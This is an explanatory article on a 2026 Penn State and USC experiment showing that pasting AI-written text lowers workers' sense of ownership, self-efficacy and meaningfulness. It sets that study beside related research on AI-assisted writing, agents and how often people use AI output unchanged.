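# Passive AI use and the meaning of work: the 2026 Penn State and USC study

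## What the study did and what it found

*Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning* is a psychology paper on how people feel about their work after artificial intelligence (AI) has written some of it. Four management researchers wrote it, and the journal *Scientific Reports* published it on 15 March 2026. In their experiment, some professionals did a short writing task without AI, some wrote a draft and had AI improve it, and some pasted in a text that AI had produced. Those who pasted enjoyed the task more and liked the result better than those who wrote without AI. But they also felt less ownership of the text, were less confident that they could do such a task without AI, and rated the work as less meaningful.

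Elena Hayoung Lee, the first author, is a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC). Her co-authors Nan Jia, a professor of strategic management, and Cheryl Wakslak, an associate professor of management and organization, also work there. The fourth author, Yidan Yin, is an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University's business school. Penn State publicized the paper in a press release of 5 June 2026, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. The results below come from that release and the paper's abstract, not the full paper.

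By the end of 2025, about 88% of organisations worldwide had put AI into at least one business function, according to a McKinsey survey that Penn State cites. Yin says earlier research had mostly looked at productivity, and at whether AI leaves workers isolated or less motivated. The four authors wanted to know how AI affects people's connection with the work itself. Their abstract, reprinted in the beSpacific blog post *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, links this question to critics of industrialisation, who feared that new machines would cut people off from their work and its meaning. The authors suggest that how people use AI may matter more than whether they use it.

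### The experiment, step by step

The team used Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for research studies, to recruit 269 professionals who worked in human resources, communications or management. The researchers wrote different tasks for different occupations so that the writing would resemble each person's everyday work. Each participant did two writing tasks and answered the same questions after each. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

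In an invented example, three participants work in human resources, and their first task is a message to staff about a change in the holiday rules. Ruth is in the manual group, which works without AI, so she writes the message herself. Owen is in the collaborative group. He writes a draft and then has an AI tool refine it. Carmen is in the passive group. She has the AI tool produce the message and pastes it into the answer box, contributing nothing to the content. A lot of everyday AI use falls between Owen's approach and Carmen's, but the researchers kept to these clear cases.

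All three then fill in a questionnaire. The researchers cared most about three ratings:

- *Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whatever the law or the byline says.
- *Self-efficacy* is a person's confidence that they can do a task, and in this study that they can do it without AI.
- *Work meaningfulness* is how purposeful and significant a person finds their job as a whole, though the researchers used the name for a rating that people gave after one short task.

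They also measured task enjoyment and outcome satisfaction, which is how pleased a person is with the result they produced.

In the second task, nobody may use AI. Ruth works as before, Owen has to write without AI polishing, and Carmen has to write a whole text herself for the first time in the session. Then they all answer the questions again.

In the second round, all three do the same kind of task under the same conditions. If people in Carmen's group still give different answers from people in Ruth's group afterwards, the most likely reason is how they did the first task. Psychologists call this a carry-over effect. Researchers often treat it as a nuisance, because being tired or practised from one condition can distort the measurement of the next. This study looked for it deliberately. A worker who uses AI on Monday may have to write without it on Tuesday, and first-round ratings alone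 would not measure any effect on Tuesday's work.

### One way of working per person

The researchers put Ruth, Owen and Carmen into groups by random assignment, which means that chance decides who goes into which condition. A computer can do this by drawing a number from one to three for each person. In *Research Methods in Psychology*, Jhangiani, Chiang, Cuttler and colleagues (2019) consider random assignment so basic that they don't call a study an experiment without some form of it.

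Random assignment matters because participants who picked their own way of working might have differed from the start. Those who chose copy and paste might well have been people who dislike writing or were in a hurry. They would probably have felt little ownership of the text however they produced it, so their low ratings would have reflected their attitudes or haste rather than the effect of pasting. Random assignment spreads such people roughly evenly across the three groups. One group can still end up with more reluctant writers than another, but the usual statistical tests allow for such chance differences.

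The study randomly assigned participants to its three groups, which gives good grounds for comparing the groups with each other. But the participants had signed up to a research platform rather than being selected at random, so there are much weaker grounds for treating them as typical of professionals in general.

Each person did the first task in only one of the three ways. HR Dive, a trade news site for people in human resources, could easily give the wrong impression that everyone worked in all three, because it wrote that the researchers asked 270 professionals to complete a series of writing tests "via three formats". If the three groups were about equal in size, each average rests on about 90 people, not 270. If everyone had worked in all three ways, Ruth would also have pasted AI text, and the second round would have lost its point because the researchers would have had nobody untouched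 by passive use to compare with Carmen. People who go through every condition can also more easily guess what the researchers expect, as Jhangiani and colleagues note. Someone who answers questions about ownership after writing a text, and again after pasting one, will probably work out the hypothesis.

Keeping people to one condition has a drawback, because they have nothing in the session to compare it with. Jhangiani and colleagues describe a demonstration by Michael Birnbaum, who asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The 9 got an average of 5.13 and the 221 got 3.10. Birnbaum attributed this to people comparing 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Ratings of ownership or satisfaction could shift in a similar way if Carmen and Ruth compare their work with different things. After the second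 task, for instance, Carmen may be judging her own message against the AI's, while Ruth can compare hers only with her own earlier message.

### The results

The table lists what Penn State reported. Each entry compares a group with the people who did manual work in both tasks, unless it describes a drop.

| Rating | Passive use, after task one | Passive use, after task two (everyone writes manually) | Collaborative use |
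| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological ownership | nearly 20% lower | no result in the release | no meaningful difference after task one |
| Self-efficacy | nearly 10% lower | still lower, no figure in the release | no meaningful difference after task one |
| Work meaningfulness | nearly 10% lower | still lower, no figure in the release | no meaningful difference after task one |
| Task enjoyment | higher (by up to 29%, see below) | large drop since task one, no figure in the release | no separate result in the release |
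| Outcome satisfaction | higher (by up to 29%, see below) | 21% lower, after a large drop since task one | protected against the drop |

The larger of the gains in enjoyment and satisfaction was 29%, but Penn State does not specify which rating it was for.

Results for collaborative use were close to those for manual work. With perhaps 90 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small difference, but they would have had a good chance of detecting a drop in ownership of around 20%.

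The 21% figure is the one most likely to mislead. In the subheading of its release, Penn State describes it as "a decline in outcome satisfaction" among people who returned to manual writing, which sounds like a fall from the first task to the second. The body of the release correctly explains that, after the second task, people from the passive group were 21% less satisfied with their text than people who had written manually all along. The passive group's satisfaction also fell sharply between the two tasks, but no public source outside the paper gives a figure for that fall.

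The word "decline" in the coverage calls for similar caution. The evidence is that Carmen's group ended up with lower self-efficacy than Ruth's. The release mentions no rating before the first task, so there is no basis for saying that Carmen's self-efficacy fell 10% from where it stood that morning. The researchers can still read the difference between the groups as an effect of passive use, because random assignment should have made them about level at the start.

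Penn State also takes the second-round results to suggest that returning to manual work does not easily undo the loss of self-efficacy and meaningfulness. The team observed only that one manual task, within the same half hour, did not undo it.

### What "20% lower" means

The percentages from the experiment are differences between the groups' average ratings. "Nearly 20% lower ownership" means that the average rating in the passive group was nearly a fifth below the average in the manual group, not that one person in five lost the feeling of ownership. The average could be the same whether everyone in the passive group felt slightly less ownership or a minority felt much less. HR Dive's article also includes a percentage that counts people, from a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 67% of regular AI users said that their job satisfaction had gone up.

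Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A statement about ownership might be "This text feels like mine" (an invented example). The researchers then averaged the answers within each group.

Sauro and Lewis, in *Three Types of Percentages*, call a comparison of this sort a relative percentage. One takes the new value, subtracts the reference value, and divides by the reference value. With invented averages of 5.0 for the manual group and 4.0 for the passive group, the sum is

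(4.0 − 5.0) / 5.0 = −0.20

or 20% lower, which on the questionnaire is a difference of one point. If the manual group had averaged 6.0, the same 20% would be 1.2 points, and if it had averaged 4.0 it would be 0.8. Sauro and Lewis warn readers to beware of relative percentages that come without their reference values, and the release has none. It is therefore hard to judge how large the differences are. Nor can one be sure that the effect on ownership was twice the effect on self-efficacy, because the two percentages start from different averages.

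The percentage gap also depends on how the scale is numbered. Percentage differences make sense for money or weight, where zero means none, but a scale from 1 to 7 has no such zero. Osherson and Lane illustrate this with temperature in *Levels of Measurement*: 80 degrees Fahrenheit is not "twice as hot" as 40, because the position of zero on the Fahrenheit scale is a historical accident. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the invented averages would fall from 5.0 and 4.0 to 4.0 and 3.0, and the gap would rise from 20% to 25%, even though everyone had given the same answers.

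Osherson and Lane add that the steps on such a scale may not be equal. Going from 3 to 4 on a question about meaning might be a bigger change of mind than going from 6 to 7. Most statisticians still accept averages of such ratings as meaningful for nearly all practical purposes. The choice of numbering doesn't affect the direction of the results, because a group that is lower on one numbering is lower on the other, but the sizes of the differences are less certain.

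The highest possible rating was 7. If the passive group's average for enjoyment or satisfaction was 29% above the manual group's, the manual group's average on that rating was at most 7 divided by 1.29, or about 5.4. People who wrote the first text themselves therefore left room on the scale for the passive group to rate the experience higher.

### The plan filed in advance

The researchers describe the experiment as pre-registered, which means that they filed a plan for running and analysing it with a registry before they collected the data. The registry keeps a dated copy that cannot be changed. According to Prolific's *Preregistering your research*, such a plan covers, among other things, the hypotheses, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people, the way of assigning them to conditions and the statistical tests. Researchers may depart from the plan later if they explain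 what they changed.

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. A large set of results nearly always contains something striking, and anyone who looks at the data first can come up with a sensible explanation for it. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* gives the example of a team that plans 100 tests and gets five "significant" results. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty, so about five of the 100 tests would be significant even if there were no real effects. A paper that discussed only those five would mislead its readers.

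Five ratings, two rounds of questions, and two AI groups to compare with the manual group make 20 comparisons. If the way of working had no effect on anything, on average about one of the 20 would still look significant by chance. The results for passive use form a more regular pattern than that, with all three main ratings lower after the first task and two of them reported as lower again after the second. However, Penn State does not list which results the team had predicted. This matters most for the later drop in satisfaction, since satisfaction was one of the two supplementary ratings. The experiment tested that drop only if the team had planned to look for it. Otherwise, the drop is a good lead that needs a second study, which is how the Center for Open Science recommends treating unplanned findings in general.

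### The follow-up survey

The experiment used only writing tasks, which the researchers had made up, so they also ran a follow-up survey of 270 people about real tasks, including tasks other than writing. The survey showed similar patterns. The two samples are easy to confuse because the writing experiment had 269 participants, which Penn State described as "about 270 professionals" and HR Dive reported as 270.

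The survey covers more kinds of work than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about causes because respondents were not assigned a way of using AI. Someone who already thinks the monthly report is pointless may well let AI write it and paste in the result. That person would appear in the survey as a passive user who finds little meaning in the task, even if the pasting had changed nothing. The experiment rules out this explanation for its own writing tasks because it randomly assigned who pasted. For the other kinds of work in the survey, either explanation or both could be true. People may use AI passively on tasks that already have little meaning for them, and this may make the tasks feel even less meaningful.

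## Passive use, collaborative use and the cases between them

Sending staff a message involves working out what it should say, drafting it, revising it and deciding that it is good enough to send. Ways of using AI differ in which of these steps the person does and which the AI does.

*Passive use*, Carmen's way, means having AI produce the text and then copying and pasting it as one's submission, without contributing to the content. Carmen hardly even chose to submit the text, since the researchers had told her to paste it. *Collaborative use*, Owen's way, means in this study writing a draft oneself and then using AI to refine it. The everyday meaning is much broader, and many people would also say they had collaborated with a chatbot if it wrote the draft and they spent an hour arguing with it over the text. We can't draw conclusions about those people from the results for Owen's group.

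Unlike Carmen, Owen had ideas and wrote sentences, and he probably put in more effort. If Carmen's group feels less ownership than his, any or all of these differences could be the reason. The researchers left out a common way of working between these two, in which AI writes the first draft and the person edits it. Dina works this way in the table, which also includes three more cases that are hard to place.

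| Way of working | Ideas | First draft | Revision | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual (Ruth) | person | person | person | person |
| Collaborative (Owen) | person | person | AI | person |
| Editing an AI draft (Dina) | AI or both | AI | person | person |
| Passive (Carmen) | AI | AI | nobody | person, in name |
| Long prompt, then paste | mostly person | AI | nobody | person |
| Careful check, no changes | AI | AI | nobody | person |
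| Agent working for hours | person sets the goal, AI does the rest | AI | AI, then perhaps the person | AI on the way, person at the end |

### Thinking first or asking AI first

An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating one of these differences, the order of work. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people through Prolific and asked them for ideas in support of a health claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Everyone could use GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that produces text) made by OpenAI. Half were randomly assigned to have it from the start, and the other half could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

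Ownership ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.97 among people who had AI from the start and 4.99 among those who thought first (p = 0.001, r = −0.496). If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one such experiment in a thousand. The r value measures the size of the gap. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who thought first would have the higher rating about three times out of four, counting ties as half.

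Creative self-efficacy, which is confidence in coming up with new and useful ideas, was also lower in the group that started with AI, at 4.63 against 5.30 (p = 0.018). Qin and colleagues had also measured it before the task. It fell from 5.09 to 4.63 in the group that started with AI and hardly changed in the other, from 5.36 to 5.30. The groups were therefore already 0.27 apart at the start, which is a fair part of the final gap of 0.67. The questions were about the task just finished ("I had a lot of good ideas during the task"), whereas those in the Penn State study were about working without AI.

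The people who started with AI could choose among the suggestions, rewrite them and add their own, so they were not passive users in Carmen's sense. This suggests that people can feel less ownership even when they don't have to copy and paste. But the locked button changed the amount of work as well as the order, because it forced people to come up with three ideas. They spent almost 12 minutes on the task on average, compared with just under 10 in the other group. Their stronger sense of ownership may simply have accurately reflected how much they had done.

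### Editing an AI draft

Dina reverses Owen's way of working. One of the workers quoted in *Context Collapse* (2026) has AI write roughly eight sentences on each newsletter story and edits them down to two or three. Participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) described similar methods, such as getting a strong AI draft and editing it by hand, and insisted that they had kept control and authorship.

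In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with 81 people, using texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they noted down the details they wanted, received an AI draft based on those details, and spent at least two minutes editing it. According to software that compares writing styles, the edited texts were closer to AI writing than to the same people's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as those they wrote alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work from an AI draft in future.

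AI wrote the first version of such a text, which is one feature of passive use. But the person contributed to the content and changed the wording, so the text lacks the main feature and should not be counted as passive. It might still score lower than Owen's text on ownership, because feeling that a text sounds like oneself is not quite the same as feeling that it is one's own.

People asked to edit AI-written text often change little or nothing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 British adults AI-written paragraphs about political questions and asked them to edit each one until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and the changes were mostly small. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. Participants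 may have left the text alone because they agreed with it, not out of laziness. They had all already written a paragraph of their own on the same question, so the AI version saved them no effort, yet they preferred it in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

### A long prompt, then copy and paste

Suppose Carmen writes a 300-word prompt explaining what changes in the holiday rules and why, whom to ask, and what happens to people who have already booked. The AI tool turns this into a message, which she pastes in without reading. AI has written every sentence, but the content is largely hers, so this is not passive use under the definition above.

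The length of the prompt doesn't determine whether the use is passive, though. She could write 300 words of instructions about tone, headings and reading level, and it would still be passive use if she let the tool decide what the message says. In the study by Qin and colleagues, a participant who had AI from the start described just having to write a sentence that prompted good arguments, and added, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all."

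The political paragraphs suggest how much the input matters. Röttger and colleagues gave the AI model either a number for how far the writer agreed with a proposition, the writer's reasons in bullet points, or the writer's full paragraph. Other people then judged the writers from their texts on 20 scales from 0 to 100. Compared with the writer's own paragraph, the AI version shifted these judgements by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the number and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 when the model was told to improve it and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. Providing a few bullet points instead of a number therefore barely reduced the shift, while providing a full draft roughly halved it. This supports treating Owen's way of working as a separate category. The results don't show how a very detailed prompt would do, since the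 writers only had to list two or more reasons.

Detailed prompts are also not the norm. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model classify 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The most common rating for how precisely users put their requests was 2 on a six-point scale, meaning a general direction without much precision. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole result in one go.

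### A check that changes nothing

A person can also read an AI text closely, check it against the facts, find nothing wrong and submit it unchanged. The submitted text is then the same as if they had pasted it in unread.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed work of this kind in a large university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether an alert is a real break-in or a false alarm. An AI system investigated alerts and drafted reports, and the analyst who closed the case was responsible for the report. Of 108 cases, the analysts filed the AI text word for word in 35, used part of the draft in 63 and wrote their own report in 10. In 34 cases they removed the AI's recommended action, usually while keeping most of the rest. For example, they might agree that a student's laptop had made an odd connection but decide, based on their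 knowledge of the campus, that nobody needed to do anything.

An analyst can leave nearly all of the text alone and still overrule the AI on the point that matters. An analyst who checks a report and then files it word for word has also made a decision. By the strict definition this is passive use, because the analyst has added nothing to the content, but it isn't thoughtless, as people usually take "passive" to mean. Some of the 35 unchanged reports may have been checked carefully and others only glanced at, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

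How much work checking takes also depends on the tool. At first the system gave its evidence only in words, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The developers then added screenshots of the original sources, so analysts could see where a claim came from without repeating the lookup. After that, analysts were much more willing to use the drafts.

In other settings, leaving AI output unedited does seem to go with giving it little thought. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who test AI systems for faults and report what they find. Participants used a tool that drafted the reports, and they submitted 150 of 160 without edits. One participant "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it" when using the tool, and felt "more related" to reports written without it.

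Checking an AI text before sending it makes a difference to the recipient, even if the check is invisible. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to the recipient, who had to verify claims or shorten a text because the sender had not. The effect of checking on the sender is less clear. No group in the Penn State experiment was asked to check an AI text and reject it if necessary, so the results do not show whether checking alone protects the sender's sense of ownership or confidence.

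### Handing the task to an agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by opening files, running programs and checking the results. If Carmen asks one to update the whole holiday policy, it may read the old policy, look up the law, draft a new version, correct it and write the message to staff. Along the way it makes choices she may never hear about, such as which exceptions to keep.

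It is no longer unusual to give an AI agent a long task. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, an agent made by OpenAI, where they work as employees or contractors. Codex began as a programming tool, but people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times from the users' requests. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, and people outside the company used it considerably less.

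When people delegate work to an agent, AI supplies most of the content and writes the draft, which are the two central features of passive use. The agent goes further by also taking over revision and many of the decisions. But users don't necessarily copy the result blindly. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in an exchange was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for over an hour's worth of human work, which suggests that users set a large task and then ask for smaller corrections. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once. About two thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one at a time.

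Setting tasks for five agents and reviewing their work is closer to managing than to writing. A person who does this may feel that they own the result as a manager owns a project, or they may feel as Carmen does about each of the five agents' work. A half-hour writing task with one pasted text is a poor guide to which is more likely.

### How 244 consultants chose to work

The participants in the Penn State experiment had no say in how they used AI. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report on professionals who could decide for themselves. They gave 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) access to GPT-4 and recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with it. The consultants read interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company, and wrote a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in (Walsh, *3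 ways to use AI*). The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was.

They found three ways of working:

- *Cyborgs* (60%) were in continuous dialogue with the AI. They decided what needed doing but left much of the how to the AI, and they questioned its answers and had it try again.
- *Centaurs* (14%) used it selectively, for instance to look up a formula or polish their own text, and kept control of both the what and the how.
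- *Self-automators* (27%) handed over the whole task in one or two prompts and accepted what came back with few or no changes.

Centaurs were the most accurate. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work and were then persuaded by its response to accept a wrong answer. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, cyborgs mostly learned how to work with AI, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill, though they worked quickly.

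Owen works most like the centaurs, the smallest group. Most consultants were cyborgs, who mixed their own thinking with the AI's at every stage. The Penn State experiment is therefore least informative about the way most of these consultants used AI.

These differences don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate, because the consultants chose their own mode. Someone who already understands how to compare brands needs AI only for an occasional formula, and is also more likely to pick the right brand. Someone who is lost may hand the whole task to AI. The centaurs were also a small group, about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%).

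### How common is passive use?

The BCG study's 27% figure for self-automators is too broad for passive use in the strict sense. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of the self-automators, or about 12% of all the consultants, changed nothing. But the consultants were ambitious and knew that researchers were watching. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that many workplaces see far more copying and pasting than this.

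Newer figures differ enormously, largely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share used unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard | consultants doing one task | about 12% |
| Shao and colleagues | conversations with Claude | 21% for trivial tasks, falling to 13% for high-stakes ones |
| Banstola and colleagues | security reports | 32% |
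| Röttger and colleagues | political paragraphs | 77% |
| *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* | audit reports | 94% |

In the last three rows, a tool gave a finished draft to people who had to hand something in. This made the draft very easy to accept, so those shares are probably too high for AI use in general. They may be about right for jobs where software works this way.

The conversations with Claude, from April and May 2026, are the best evidence on everyday use. The AI model that classified them counted a conversation as *direct use* if the person seemed to take the answer without edits or further questions. Shao and colleagues think the true share is lower, because people may edit a text after they leave the chat. But the classification can also undercount passive use. Someone who tells Claude to make a text shorter, then friendlier, and then pastes it in can count as having *adapted*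 it. By the definition used here, that person may well be a passive user, since none of the content is theirs. *Adapted* was the most common category at every level of stakes.

The same study classed 72% of conversations as led by people, which meant only that the AI needed human input to complete the task. The AI worked alone or with minimal input in 18% of conversations overall, and in 59% of those for making slides. In November 2025, Anthropic sorted conversations on the same website by its own criteria and classed 45% as automated. The gap between 45% and 18% is so wide that it is probably due more to the different criteria than to any change in how people worked over the following six months.

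The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports a survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the United States in which six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking". Those respondents could have rewritten every sentence afterwards, so this figure doesn't measure how many people copied and pasted AI output either.

None of these sources gives the share of workers who use AI passively, or the share of working time they spend doing so. The large Claude study also leaves out Anthropic's agents, to which people hand over the most work.

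## Psychological ownership: the feeling that the work is one's own

Of the three main ratings, the feeling of ownership differed most between passive use and manual work, by nearly 20%. Ruth may think of her message about the holiday rules as hers and be annoyed when a colleague rewrites it, even though her employer probably holds the copyright.

### How the feeling develops

Researchers who study ownership of AI-assisted work usually start from a theory by the management scholars Pierce, Kostova and Dirks. In *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (2001), they argued that employees can come to feel that parts of their working life belong to them. In a 2003 review, *The State of Psychological Ownership*, they traced this feeling to people's wish to affect their surroundings, express who they are, and have a place of their own.

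Their earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, describes how the feeling develops. People come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it intimately, or putting something of themselves into it. Any one of these can be enough, and more of each should make the feeling stronger. The three scholars drew these ideas from older work in psychology and philosophy and offered them as propositions for others to test.

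The more **control** people have over a thing, the more it should feel like theirs. Pierce and colleagues expected employees to feel more ownership of a job that gives them autonomy or a say in decisions, and less in an organisation that settles everything by central rules. Carmen had no control over what her message said, while Owen decided what his should say before he used the AI tool.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York, with a different amount of control over each. Participants wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in one by GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), picked one from three AI postcards, and received one with no choice. They felt more in control when they could edit than when they could only pick or receive. But they said all three kinds of AI postcard should belong to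 the AI more than the self-written one should, with no clear difference among the three. People who felt more in control did tend to claim more of the text for themselves. Light editing may therefore add little to the feeling of ownership, though 30 people are too few to rule out a modest gain, and Dina can change far more than 30 words.

**Intimate knowledge.** Pierce and colleagues cite the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that a gardener comes to feel that the garden belongs to him after working in it long enough. Ruth remembers which sentence in her message gave her trouble and why she left out the exception for part-time staff, whereas Carmen may not have read hers to the end.

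Students describe something similar. Li, Xian and Du (2026) interviewed 50 students at five Chinese universities for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*. When students had handed over the planning and reasoning to AI, they said they could hardly remember or explain the work. They reported more ownership when they had planned first, judged the AI's output and revised it in their own voice. These are self-reports, and students who understood the subject may have found it easier to plan.

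Someone who checks an AI text closely and changes nothing might also feel some ownership of it, because they know it much better than Carmen knows hers.

People can invest themselves in a piece of work by putting time, skill, ideas or even their values into it. Pierce and colleagues thought creating something was probably the most powerful way to do this. They expected complex jobs to allow this investment and standardised, routine jobs to prevent it. Copying and pasting AI output turns writing into a routine job.

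Owen invests himself in his first draft, although the AI tool may replace some of his wording. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had tried writing with AI, and distinguished ownership of the style, ownership of the ideas, and ownership that comes from effort. Owen gives up some of the style but keeps the ideas and most of the effort. This may suit an office message better than a poem. In earlier research that Carrera and colleagues cite, academic writers cared most about owning their ideas and content, while creative writers cared more about the language.

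Other experiments fit this account. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites a study in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as the editor. The paper's own participants felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts.

### Authorship, legal ownership and responsibility

A person can sign a text, hold the rights to it and answer for its mistakes without feeling that it is theirs.

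Authorship means whose name goes on the work. Participants in the study by Draxler and colleagues uploaded their postcards to a website and typed an author's name into an empty box. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. Most of the others signed with their own name, even though they generally thought the text should belong to the AI. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant argued that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another worried that friends would be offended to learn that the sender hadn't bothered to write.

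In a second study, 96 people each received a finished postcard and chose the author from a menu that included the AI. This time 71 named it. The studies differed in other ways, but people in the first one may well have left out the AI partly because they had only an empty box to fill in and didn't think of naming it. People's feelings about the text only weakly predicted whom they named, with a correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The same 96 people also received a postcard supposedly written for them by a person called Sasha. They claimed slightly less ownership of that postcard than of the AI's, so it may matter whether another person has a claim to the work. Both studies date from 2022, and people may have become more used to disclosing AI use since then.

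The ownership question in these studies was "To whom should this text belong?" It is more about rights than feelings, and someone could believe that a text should belong to the AI's makers while feeling quite attached to it.

Legal ownership is about who holds the rights. Draxler and colleagues note that OpenAI gave its customers full rights over the text they produced with GPT-3, so a customer could easily own a text legally without feeling that it was theirs. The two kinds of ownership can also support each other. Pierce and colleagues give the example of a law firm partner, whose legal share brings a right of control, which may in turn make the firm feel like the partner's own.

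Responsibility means having to answer for the result. The security analysts described earlier were responsible for reports that an AI system had largely written, whether or not they felt attached to them. Pierce and colleagues expected responsibility to create a feeling of ownership over time, because people put care and energy into whatever they have to answer for. This may be one reason researchers often measure the two together. The four-question ownership scale in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) includes a question on responsibility. If pasted text scores lower on such a scale, people may feel less attached to it, less answerable for it, or both. An employer would probably worry more about people feeling less answerable for their work than about them feeling less attached to it.

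### Were people only reporting what they had done?

The researchers told Carmen to paste in text that an AI had written, then asked her whether it felt like hers. It would be odd if she said yes. The low ratings may show only that people in her group followed instructions and described the result honestly. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected.

This is a serious objection, and it makes the ownership result the least surprising of the main findings. But if people were only reporting who wrote the text, the passive group should have averaged close to the bottom of the scale, since they contributed nothing. The gap between the groups was less than 20%, so if the passive group had averaged 2 out of 7, the people who wrote every word themselves would have averaged less than 2.5, which is hard to believe. Many of those who pasted must have chosen answers nearer the middle.

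People also report less ownership when using the AI's words is optional. Zhang and colleagues had 176 people write an email without AI, and a project proposal and a cover letter with an AI tool, in varying order. The tool suggested one sentence at a time, only when asked, and writers could ignore its suggestions. AI supplied around 30% of the words in the assisted texts. On a scale from 1 to 7, ownership was about one point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of the gap may be due to the email being a different kind of text.

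Another part of that experiment avoids this problem. A randomly chosen half of the participants got suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. They used about five percentage points more AI text than the others, yet rated their ownership 0.43 points higher. If the ratings depended only on how much of the text participants had written themselves, they should have been lower. Providing a writing sample may itself have felt like a contribution, but in that case the ratings would still depend on more than who wrote the words.

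### Goals written by AI

A better test is whether ownership ratings predict anything people do later. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults wrote at least 100 words about their past year. A random half then wrote three personal goals. The other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written for them based on their accounts of the year. Because both groups typed out their goals, the main difference was who had composed them.

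The AI's goals were better by the usual checklist, on which a good goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. A second AI model rated the AI-written goals an average of 4.69 out of 5 and the self-written ones 3.70, and human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But people in the AI group felt less ownership of their goals, averaging 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 among people who had written their own.

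Chi and colleagues report this gap as *d* = 1.38. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The standard deviations were 1.90 in the AI group and 0.86 in the other, which combine to about 1.47:

d = (6.22 − 4.19) / 1.47 ≈ 1.38

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and a *d* of 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen person who wrote their own goals would report more ownership than a randomly chosen person from the AI group about five times in six. Unlike a percentage gap, *d* does not depend on the number a scale starts at. Penn State's release reports a gap of nearly 20% but gives no standard deviations, so nobody can calculate *d* for that gap.

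The spread of ratings in the AI group is also a reason to doubt the objection. Everyone in that group had the same instructions, yet some felt that the goals were very much theirs and others hardly at all. If participants had merely repeated the instructions, their ratings would have been similar.

Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Of the 169 who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of the 163 in the AI group. The AI group also remembered their goals less well, even though those goals contained more numbers and deadlines. One would expect this if writing something helps a person get to know it.

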